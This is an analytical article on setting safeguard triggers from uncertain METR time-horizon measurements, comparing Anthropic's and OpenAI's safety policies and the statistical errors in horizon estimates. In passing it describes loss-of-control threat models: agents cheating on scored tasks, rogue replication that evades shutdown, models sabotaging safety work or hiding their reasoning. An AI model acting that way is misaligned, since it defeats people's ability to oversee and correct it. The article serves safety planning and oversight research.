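# Designing loss-of-control safeguard triggers when AI time-horizon measurements are uncertain

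## What a time-horizon trigger is

A time-horizon trigger is a rule, written in advance, that requires a company developing an AI agent to start a safeguard once the agent's measured time horizon reaches a set value. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes with a given success rate. Safeguards could include tighter security, closer monitoring, limits on internal use or a halt to training. The aim is to have the safeguard working before there is a serious risk of loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system.

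Most published horizons come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, shows why such a rule is hard to apply. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee pointed out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

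Suppose a developer had promised to switch on a safeguard at a time horizon of 40 hours, a full working week. The best estimate for Opus 4.6 is less than a third of that limit, but the top of the interval is well over it. Two reviewers could therefore cite the same test and disagree about whether to switch the safeguard on, depending on whether they went by the estimate or the top of the interval. Repeating the test would not settle the matter, because METR's suite had no 40-hour tasks, and its hardest ones took people about 30 hours. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR has since added far longer and more open-ended tasks. However, METR's own account of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes those capabilities as getting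 harder to measure.

### From timed tasks to a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another took people 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading tool with custom code for graphics processors took them eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and those working on the longer ones earned bonuses for finishing and for speed. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, though the researchers estimated it for 21 tasks. The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or longer (METR, 2026).

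METR then has an agent attempt the same tasks. An agent is a model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and returns the results of its actions. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six independent runs per task, each with a limit on time and on the amount of text the model may process. Each run is scored as a success or a failure. If a task has a graded score, a run succeeds when it reaches a cut-off set at roughly human performance. Reviewers also look for runs in which the agent cheated to get its score, and correct the results.

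What remains is a list of human times with successes and failures beside them. Through these points METR fits a logistic curve:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds at a task, t is the task's human time, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fit gives h and β for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β describes how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer.

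The 80% horizon lies on the same curve. A success rate of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so β(log h − log t) must equal log 4 (in natural logarithms). Solving for t gives:

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

Take two invented agents, both with a 50% horizon of two hours but with different slopes.

| Slope | Success at 30 minutes | at 2 hours | at 8 hours | at 40 hours | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
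| β = 1 | 80% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 30 minutes |
| β = 0.6 | 70% | 50% | 30% | 14% | 12 minutes |

The agent with the flatter curve has the shorter 80% horizon but is almost three times as likely to finish a 40-hour task. Both slopes occur in practice. Kwa and colleagues measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, which gives a β of about 1. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for the later Claude Opus 4.5, which gives a β of about 0.6. In a METR note on common misreadings, one of the method's main authors warns against treating the 80% figure as a separate measurement. Two parameters fix the whole curve, so better results on very hard tasks can flatten it and lower a model's 80% horizon even though the model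 has only improved.

A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can still succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and always failed about a third. On the remaining third, the outcome varied from run to run.

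The formula converts a time horizon into a success rate on 40-hour tasks. At a slope of 1, a true horizon of 12 hours would mean that Opus 4.6 completes 23% of them. The rate would be 11% at one end of the interval and 62% at the other. These rates are extrapolations that assume every doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling elsewhere, so going from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This is mildly good news for a trigger set at many hours, since the uneven stretch is far below it.

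### Difficulty, not running time

The hours in a 12-hour time horizon measure how difficult a task is by how long it would take a human expert. People often misread them as the time an agent can work unattended. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people. A designer who misread the figure might schedule a human check every 12 hours, and the agent could then complete a 12-hour task between two checks.

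Adding more work does not lengthen a horizon either. METR treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split them up. METR's long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

A 40-hour trigger is too vague unless it specifies whose hours it means. Time horizons are based on how long tasks take a competent newcomer, such as a freshly hired engineer. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for longer work, a 40-hour task on the horizon scale might take a maintainer two to eight hours.

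### Why long horizons bear on loss of control

An AI system that escaped human control would have to carry out a plan of many steps, recovering from its own errors while people tried to stop it. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons largely to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, both of which such a plan would need. In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model of November 2025, METR says it expects two developments to come before any serious risk of an AI takeover. One is rogue replication, in which AI systems become able to acquire and keep the resources they run on and to evade shutdown. The other is the automation of AI research, which METR defines as speeding up researchers more than tenfold. Research consists largely of long tasks, and if AI systems did most of it, their abilities could grow faster than people's ability to oversee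 them. This process has begun. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had up to late 2025.

The link between time horizon and loss-of-control risk is still indirect. METR's suite consists of tidy tasks that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness" on a scale from 0 to 16, and each extra point lowered success by about eight percentage points at a given task length. No task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score at least 9. OpenAI's 46% at two to four hours also looks modest beside the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February,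 although OpenAI used its own tasks and time estimates. A horizon also measures only what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do, and METR did not assess the alignment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A model that quietly sabotaged its developer's safety work could weaken human control without either of METR's two precursors. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes that the benchmark provides almost no information about large-scale risks. This is a fair objection to treating a long horizon as proof of danger, but METR mostly makes the opposite inference, from a short horizon to low risk. Agents rarely do as well in real settings as on benchmarks, so a short horizon is decent evidence that rogue replication and full research automation are still out of reach. A trigger only needs to mark the point at which the horizon is too long to provide that evidence. Even a short horizon provides little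 reassurance about sabotage.

### The parts of a trigger

A usable trigger has four parts. One is the danger threshold, the true horizon by which a safeguard must already be working. "True" here means the figure that the method would give with unlimited tasks of the same kind and exact human times. Testing can't determine this threshold, so someone has to judge how capable a system must be before it could do the harm in question. METR came close to stating a threshold for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, projected the fastest plausible growth over the next six months and arrived at a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Most reasonable projections stayed under 20 hours, which METR still considered below the level necessary for catastrophic risk. That puts the danger threshold above 20 hours, but METR didn't specify how far above.

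The safeguard is the measure that the trigger starts. The lead time is how long the safeguard takes to become effective after the trigger fires. Closer monitoring may need only weeks, while security strong enough to stop a determined thief from copying a model may need far longer. Horizons keep growing in the meantime, so work on the safeguard has to begin at a lower value, the action line. If horizons double at a steady pace, the arithmetic is short:

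action line = danger threshold × 2^(−lead time / doubling time)

If the danger threshold is 40 hours, the lead time is six months and the time horizon doubles every four months, as it has recently in METR's data, the action line is about 14 hours. With the older doubling time of seven months, it is about 22 hours. Using the faster pace, the rule might be that the company starts building the stronger security if the 50% horizon on TH1.1 reaches 14 hours, and has it running within six months. Anthropic's safety policy allows a similar head start because its threshold for AI-accelerated research applies if the company observes or expects progress at twice the earlier pace, as Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

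Time also passes before a trigger can fire. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and a company may use a model internally before outsiders can test it. A designer who counts the months from the published figure therefore has less warning than the formula gives.

### False alarms and missed thresholds

A trigger that relies on an uncertain measurement can fail in two ways. It can fire while the true horizon is still below the danger threshold (a false alarm), or the true horizon can pass the threshold before the trigger fires (a missed threshold). Either could have happened with Opus 4.6. If the trigger fires when METR's best estimate reaches 14 hours, the estimate of 12 hours would not set it off, and the company would have missed the threshold if the true horizon was already 45 hours. If the trigger instead fires when the top of the interval reaches 14 hours, the upper bound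 of 66 hours would set it off at once, and the company would have slowed its work for a danger that had not arrived if the true horizon was 12 hours.

Lowering the action line makes missed thresholds less common but false alarms more common. To reduce both, a designer needs a better measurement, which for horizons of this length means more long tasks and more accurate data on how long humans take to complete tasks.

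The definition of a false alarm is strict. A trigger that fires at 14 hours, early enough to prepare for a danger threshold of 40 hours, counts as a false alarm on the day it fires, even though it has done what its designer wanted. In that case, the only consequence is that the company starts early, perhaps by a few months. The consequences are much worse if growth then stalls and the safeguard stays in place for years against a level of ability that no model reaches, or if the safeguard is a halt to training that takes effect the same day. Avoiding a missed threshold does not guarantee safety, because even when the trigger fires before the danger threshold, the safeguard can come too late if the lead time is longer than planned or the horizon doubles faster than expected.

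## How safety policies and evaluators use horizon figures

Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that tie safeguards to what their models can do, and METR has compared time horizons with the level that would start to concern it. These are the closest precedents for a time-horizon trigger. Some rely on a number, and others on a description of an ability or the company's own judgment. A critic of OpenAI proposed the only rule that would stop development at a set horizon, and no company has adopted it.

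### Anthropic's task-length checkpoint

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework published in September 2023, used a test score to decide when a model needed stronger protection (Anthropic, 2023). A model reached the threshold when it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself, which Anthropic defined as a "50% aggregate success rate" on a list of tasks. The stronger protection, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), included security that would make it hard for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal the model. Anthropic promised to pause training if its protections fell behind. To allow for error, it also set a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and the danger level.

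This trigger lasted about 13 months. In October 2024 Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint", which would lead to more testing and faster preparation but would no longer automatically require ASL-3 protection. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had come to believe that models at the original level did not need that protection, and that tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be too cautious. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold buffer. In a review of its first year under the policy, it conceded that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and that its methods could not predict a buffer with confidence.

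Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a checkpoint by task length, as the "ability to autonomously perform a wide range of 2-8 hour software engineering tasks". If a model could not do this, Anthropic considered that enough to rule out a higher threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The checkpoint was also, in effect, a trigger for action, because by the time a model reached it, Anthropic aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, to report on its progress and to begin testing for the higher threshold.

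Anthropic did not say how often a model had to succeed or how wide a "wide range" of tasks was, so reviewers could apply different standards. A lenient reviewer might require success on half of all two-hour tasks, which corresponds to a 50% horizon of two hours. A strict one might require success on 80% of eight-hour tasks. On the logistic curve, that takes a 50% horizon of 32 hours if the slope is 1 and about 80 hours if the slope is 0.6. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, would have passed the lenient test in the summer of 2025, while Claude Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, would still have failed the strict one in February 2026.

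If Anthropic could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, its default was to act as though the model had crossed it. In a footnote, Anthropic accepted that it might do this for "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to the threshold. This default is worth borrowing because it settles in advance what happens when a test is inconclusive.

Opus 4.6 made the default harder to apply. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that the model did not cross the researcher threshold, but admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which served much of the purpose of the safety case that crossing the threshold would have required. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy, and the current version has no task-length checkpoint.

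Outside commentators disagree about this shift from scores to judgments. On the page for *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with AI safety researchers, a critic called the 2024 version "almost maximally flexible" because Anthropic had fixed neither the tests nor the responses to them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the 2026 rewrite still relies largely on self-reporting, but says that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep. The critic is right that outsiders lost something they could check. But if Anthropic's account is correct, the original score was also set at the wrong level, and a company has a good excuse to drop a trigger that fires while capabilities are still harmless.

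### A threshold for the pace of progress

Anthropic's current threshold for automated research, in version 3.4 of July 2026, is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress speeds up dramatically. For the speed-up to count, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of overall capability improvement. The new rate must be double both what the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that progress would accelerate further if the trend continued.

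Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year triples both computing power and efficiency, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

The threshold is set at a factor of two, but there is no prescribed way to measure this. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February. In April it clarified that it meant progress, not productivity. In July it excluded cases where AI tools make a large difference but overall progress is steady or slowing, and acknowledged that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize".

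*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported in August that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than twofold. METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated from the company's figures that the factor was 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not. With the estimate only 0.03 below the twofold threshold and no agreed measure, it's hard to see how the data could have settled the question.

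Anthropic then used a forecast to declare the threshold met in its S-1, the document that a US company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the filing. In the original of 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amendment of 10 November, it said it had determined that it met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and explicitly not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published a safety report saying that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other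 about where the research is heading.

The word "expect" lets the threshold apply before a benchmark shows faster progress. Any trigger will need to do this, because by the time the benchmark shows it, the company has already carried out the research behind it. But outsiders can't check an expectation. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it foresees or when, and Zinner points out that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models. Cotra, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, took METR's evidence on research acceleration to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

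It is also unclear what the determination triggered. The policy's plans for this stage include ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, and complete logs of critical development work, which AI systems would search for threats. Anthropic separates these plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, such as security against the strongest attackers, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. It promises to delay development only in special cases, for example when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a comparable model. The policy does firmly require an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model. But a model counts as highly capable only if it crosses the threshold, and Anthropic has said that Mythos 5.2 did not. Because Anthropic declared the threshold met for its research as a whole, and for no model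 in particular, it is uncertain whether the review requirement applies.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next base model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had already mentioned a recent delay of more than a month in the original S-1, two weeks before the determination, so the trigger may not have caused the delay, though it looks that way. Amodei also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. If a trigger named its safeguard and a deadline, outsiders could tell whether such measures followed from it.

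### OpenAI's fivefold speed-up and the two-month proposal

OpenAI's equivalent is the Preparedness Framework. Its highest risk level, Critical, also covers AI systems that improve AI, and again there are two ways to reach it. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", though OpenAI gives no test for this. The other is AI bringing about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its model o1 to o3, which would have to take about four weeks. At the Critical level, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security controls. This consequence is much firmer than the one in Anthropic's policy, but the threshold is much higher.

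The LessWrong post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the halt would come too late. If "several months" means six, then six months at five times the 2024 pace would bring two and a half years of progress at that pace. The post rounds this to about three years, and charitably assumes that the speed-up reaches fivefold at once and goes no further. The superhuman researcher would also come too late to serve as a warning, because the danger would already have arrived.

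The other main objection is that nobody could tell whether the condition had been met. OpenAI does not define a generational improvement, explain how to compare releases, or specify the number of months. Existing measurements are also rough. The post cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how fast pretraining efficiency improves, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and notes that recent gains have come largely from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely. A fivefold change would be detectable despite this threefold uncertainty if it lasted. The missing definitions are a more serious problem because OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition had been met. In its report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked risk for which it named no outside evaluator. OpenAI may also lower its safeguards, under certain conditions, if a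 competitor releases a comparable system without comparable protection.

As a replacement, the post proposes that development halt when METR's 50% horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. A good researcher working without AI needs roughly that long to write a paper that a leading machine-learning conference accepts. The post concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary and may even be too permissive, but argues that a company should commit to something concrete.

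This comes closer to a usable trigger than anything in the two companies' policies, because it specifies a measure, a success rate, a value, a safeguard and a judge. But "two months" is ambiguous. Human time counts hours of work, so two months at 40 hours a week is about 350 hours. Counted around the clock, it is about 1,440. The post puts the trigger roughly two years away if horizons double every three and a half months. Starting from the 12 hours that METR measured for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, reaching 1,440 hours would take 24 months, which matches that estimate. Reaching 350 hours would take only 17 months, until the summer of 2027.

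The uncertainty in the starting point matters even more. The 350-hour line is 21 months away if Opus 4.6 starts at 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, but a little over eight months away if it starts at 66 hours, the top. The true horizon could therefore have passed the line in the autumn of 2026. The tasks in TH1.1 are far too short to confirm this.

The comparison with a conference paper is also loose, because METR's tasks are tidier than research. A model with a 50% horizon of two months on those tasks would probably write an acceptable paper less than half the time, so the trigger would fire somewhat before models reach the ability it is meant to mark. Erring early is sensible for a trigger that halts development, but the loose comparison weakens the case for choosing two months rather than one or four.

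### METR's level of concern

METR has no power to halt anything, and it treats the horizon as one part of an argument. When it evaluated GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, it concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to lead to rogue replication or the automation of AI research. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls this a big step forward in assessing the risk of catastrophic loss of control, but adds that the approach will need considerable work as models improve.

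In its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, METR projected a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. To calculate this, METR resampled its test data many times. Each sample gave one plausible horizon for the model and one plausible growth rate for OpenAI's models. METR projected each horizon forward at its paired growth rate, starting from a date before the model's release because OpenAI could have been using something similar internally for a while. The worst case for each future date was the value that 97.5% of the projections stayed below.

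The worst case therefore allows for errors in the test as well as for growth. The best estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, the top of the 95% interval was 5 hours 50 minutes, and the projection is 2.3 times that upper bound. A designer can copy this procedure to produce a figure for the end of the lead time, which the reviewer can compare with the danger threshold.

METR believed that most projection methods would give an upper bound below 20 hours, and it judged even a 20-hour horizon too short for catastrophic risk. Agents with that horizon would still fail at least half the time on tasks longer than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it. Their 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so they would often fail on a day's work. METR also had examples of agents falling short of their benchmark results in practice. Some agents that could solve hour-long coding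 problems made catastrophic errors when running a vending machine. In early 2025, when horizons were about an hour, METR found that AI gave experienced open-source developers little or no gain in productivity.

METR argued that speeding up research tenfold would require agents reliable enough to work with minimal oversight. If an agent writes code instantly but a person needs 10% of the original working time to review and correct it, the work can go at most ten times faster. METR expected detailed review to take longer than that in at least some areas. Rogue replication would need a different kind of reliability, because the agent would have to keep its resources while police and fraud investigators tried to find it.

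None of these figures establishes a danger threshold. METR found a projected upper bound of 20 hours acceptable, so it would be a mistake for a policy to treat 20 hours as the level at which danger begins. The two-month proposal, at 350 working hours, is more than 17 times as long. A designer who wants a threshold between the two has to justify it based on the harm in question, as METR did.

The forecast has held up only moderately well. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, two months before the date of the forecast's 13-hour worst case. This doesn't refute the projection, which was for OpenAI's models, because Opus 4.6 came from a different company and METR measured it on a revised suite. But a competitor nearly reached the worst case within three months, so the forecast did not give the industry a generous margin. METR had warned that it could not rule out a break in the trend. It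 also relied on statements from OpenAI that it had not verified, including assurances that OpenAI had shared any techniques known to improve performance drastically and that training had not pushed the model to hide its reasoning. If a trigger depends on an outside evaluator, the company must be required to supply such information.

METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess loss-of-control risk for each company as a whole instead of model by model. Capability tests and extrapolations are part of the evidence, alongside real-world impacts and information from the companies.

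### Which estimate, which interval, which suite

The table sets the precedents side by side according to what a reviewer would need to know in order to apply them.

| Precedent | Kind of rule | Success rate | Estimate or upper bound | Tasks or measure | What it starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 trigger | Number | 50% in aggregate | Not specified, but with a sixfold buffer in scale | Listed tasks | ASL-3 protection |
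| Anthropic's 2–8 hour checkpoint | Description | Not specified | Not specified | "Wide range" of software tasks | Security work, further tests |
| Anthropic's current pace threshold | Judgment around a number | Does not apply | Observed or expected | No fixed measure | Plans, reports, some outside review |
| OpenAI's Critical speed-up | Number without a measure | Does not apply | Not specified | No fixed measure | Halt |
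| Two-month proposal | Number | 50% | Not specified | METR's horizon, version not specified | Halt |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Judgment | 50% | Upper bound of a projection | METR's 170 tasks | Nothing automatic |

Only METR says which end of the uncertainty interval it uses. For Opus 4.6, that choice would determine whether the model was past METR's 20-hour mark. A trigger also needs to specify the interval's confidence level. A 95% interval has a higher upper bound than an 80% interval from the same data, so a trigger that refers only to "the upper bound" lets a company choose the confidence level after seeing the result.

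A policy can also leave the task suite unspecified. The two-month proposal refers to METR's horizon, but METR has already replaced its original tasks with TH1.1 and then added longer ones. Small decisions within a single suite can also change the result. When METR removed seven tasks it had identified as problematic, the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR could disregard the difference because both figures were far below any level that worried it. If a trigger had been set at three hours, removing those tasks would have made it fire.

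## How far a horizon estimate can be wrong

Removing seven tasks shifted the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 28%, but errors can be much larger than that. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from less than half the best estimate to more than five times it, and it leaves out several sources of error. To decide how much margin a trigger needs, a designer has to work out the size and direction of each error and check whether the published interval already covers it.

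Testing on more tasks reduces random error but does not correct bias. Random error comes from chance, such as which tasks METR happened to write. It usually falls with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes four times as many. Bias pushes every result in the same direction. If the people who timed the tasks were twice as slow as typical experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, and having the same people time a thousand more tasks would not fix that.

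### Too few tasks

The 228 tasks in TH1.1 range from one second to about 30 hours. They also differ in subject and messiness, so a model's success at a given length depends on which kinds of task are common there. METR named this as the most important source of uncertainty in a March 2026 research note. Tasks were even scarcer in the original suite. The best models of 2025 had horizons of one to four hours, and *how to game the metr plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in that range.

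METR estimates this error with a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates the chance involved in choosing tasks. The tasks are grouped into about 80 families of similar tasks, with up to 20 in each. METR draws families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. It fits the curve to this resampled suite, records the horizon and repeats the process. The interval covers the middle 95% of the recorded horizons.

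Drawing whole families matters because a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so 20 similar tasks provide less information than 20 unrelated ones. METR also gives each task in a family of n tasks a weight of 1/√n when it fits the curve, so a family of 16 counts four times as much as a single unrelated task instead of 16 times.

The interval around a horizon estimate often runs from half the estimate to double it. For models whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, it extends much further upwards.

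| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | Top of 95% interval | Top divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Original | 2 h 42 min | 5 h 50 min | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Original | 4 h 49 min | Over 20 h | Over 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | TH1.1 | 11 h 59 min | 66 h | 5.5 |

According to The Decoder, METR attributed the high upper limit for Opus 4.5 to noise from limited test data. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, which significantly narrowed the intervals for recent models. A month later, Opus 4.6 also came close to the limit of what the larger suite could measure.

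The bootstrap resamples only METR's existing tasks, which include no 40-hour tasks and no projects whose success is a matter of opinion. The resulting interval therefore doesn't account for other kinds of work, where METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude.

### Public and private tasks

About 15% of the tasks in TH1.1 are public, so a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. That would raise the model's measured horizon without making it more capable in general. *How to game the metr plot* adds that the topics of the 14 tasks between one and four hours long were public, which would help a company that wanted a high score. A reply to the post grants that single measurements are noisy and easy to game, but argues that a six-year trend, repeated in other datasets, is much harder to dismiss. That is a good defense of the trend, but a safeguard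 trigger depends on a single model's measurement.

As a check, METR recalculated the horizons using private tasks alone. Most 50% horizons moved by 5 to 10%, in either direction, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A trigger set at 10 hours would have fired on the full-suite estimate but not on the private-task estimate.

Almost all of the difference came from RE-Bench, a set of five public research-engineering tasks in which the agent must optimise something. On four of the five, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on other optimisation tasks. METR suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter,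 which seems the more likely explanation. If so, the interval already accounts for the drop, since 7 hours is well above the lower limit of about 5. The interval would not account for the model having trained on the answers.

### The shape of the curve

METR's logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but real agents sometimes fail them, and these failures have a large effect on the estimated horizon. For each attempt, the fit adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to the actual outcome. Suppose an agent fails 10 of 100 attempts at easy tasks. If a steep curve predicted 99.9% success, the penalty is about 6.9 for each failure, or 69 in total. If a flatter curve predicted 90%, the penalty for all 100 attempts is only about 33. The best fit is therefore flatter than it would be for the longer tasks alone. For a strong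 model, the flatter curve raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizons as if it had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these hypothetical results were better than the real ones, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

METR then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. One capped the predicted success rate at 99.5%, to allow for occasional slips on trivial tasks. Another gave all models the same slope, and others estimated the shape of the curve from the data. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR had also recently corrected a fitting mistake that had inflated the 50% horizons of recent models.

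METR tested each alternative by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the model's results on it. The curve with a shared slope did best, and it gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes. Fithian and co-author Drew Nguyen repeated the comparison in October 2026, and the shared slope beat METR's standard curve on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. This is good evidence that the published 12 hours is too high for the tasks in the suite.

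With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, about a fifth in METR's fit, so it adds no information about a model. METR (2026) had already called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought" and suggested that a more flexible curve would be better. It had kept the logistic curve partly to make the method easy to understand. The post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* estimates that published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude, whereas METR's comparison gives a factor of two.

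Using a horizon with a higher reliability threshold would make these problems worse. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because an accurate estimate would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the estimate.

### Errors in the human times

Every horizon also depends on how long people take to complete the tasks, and METR's bootstrap treats those times as exact. METR compared different people's times on the same tasks and estimates that 80% of single timings are within about a factor of three of the task's true length. If four people complete a task, the geometric mean of their times should be within a factor of about 1.6, with the same 80% confidence.

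Many tasks don't have four successful timings. For 29% of the suite, METR had no usable human times and used an expert's estimate instead. When METR compared such estimates with later timings, 80% were within a factor of four. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that the times for long tasks are guesses more often than those for short ones. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example from METR's data, which listed the easy version of one task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

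Even random errors in estimates of how long tasks take humans can bias the horizon. Suppose many tasks truly take 8 hours, but the estimates for them range from 2 to 30 hours. The tasks labelled as 30 hours will mostly be 8-hour tasks with bad estimates, and a model that solves them gets credit for 30-hour work. This raises the 50% horizon of models whose horizons are close to the longest tasks in the suite, while the 80% horizon tends to be too low.

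METR used two methods to estimate the size of this bias. The simpler one counted every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task. This lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated lengths cannot explain the long horizons.

The other method, called simulation and extrapolation, adds more noise to the human times to find out what noise does. METR created 200 altered datasets at each level of extra noise, refitted the curve to each, and described the effect on the horizon as follows:

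horizon with added noise / published horizon = e^(bλ)

Here λ is the amount of added noise as a multiple of the noise already in the data, so setting λ to −1 gives an estimate with no noise. For Opus 4.6, b is about 0.45, and removing the noise lowers the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. But doubling the noise sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes raised it by 150%. METR's rough figure for the best models is a 30% reduction, but METR cannot rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

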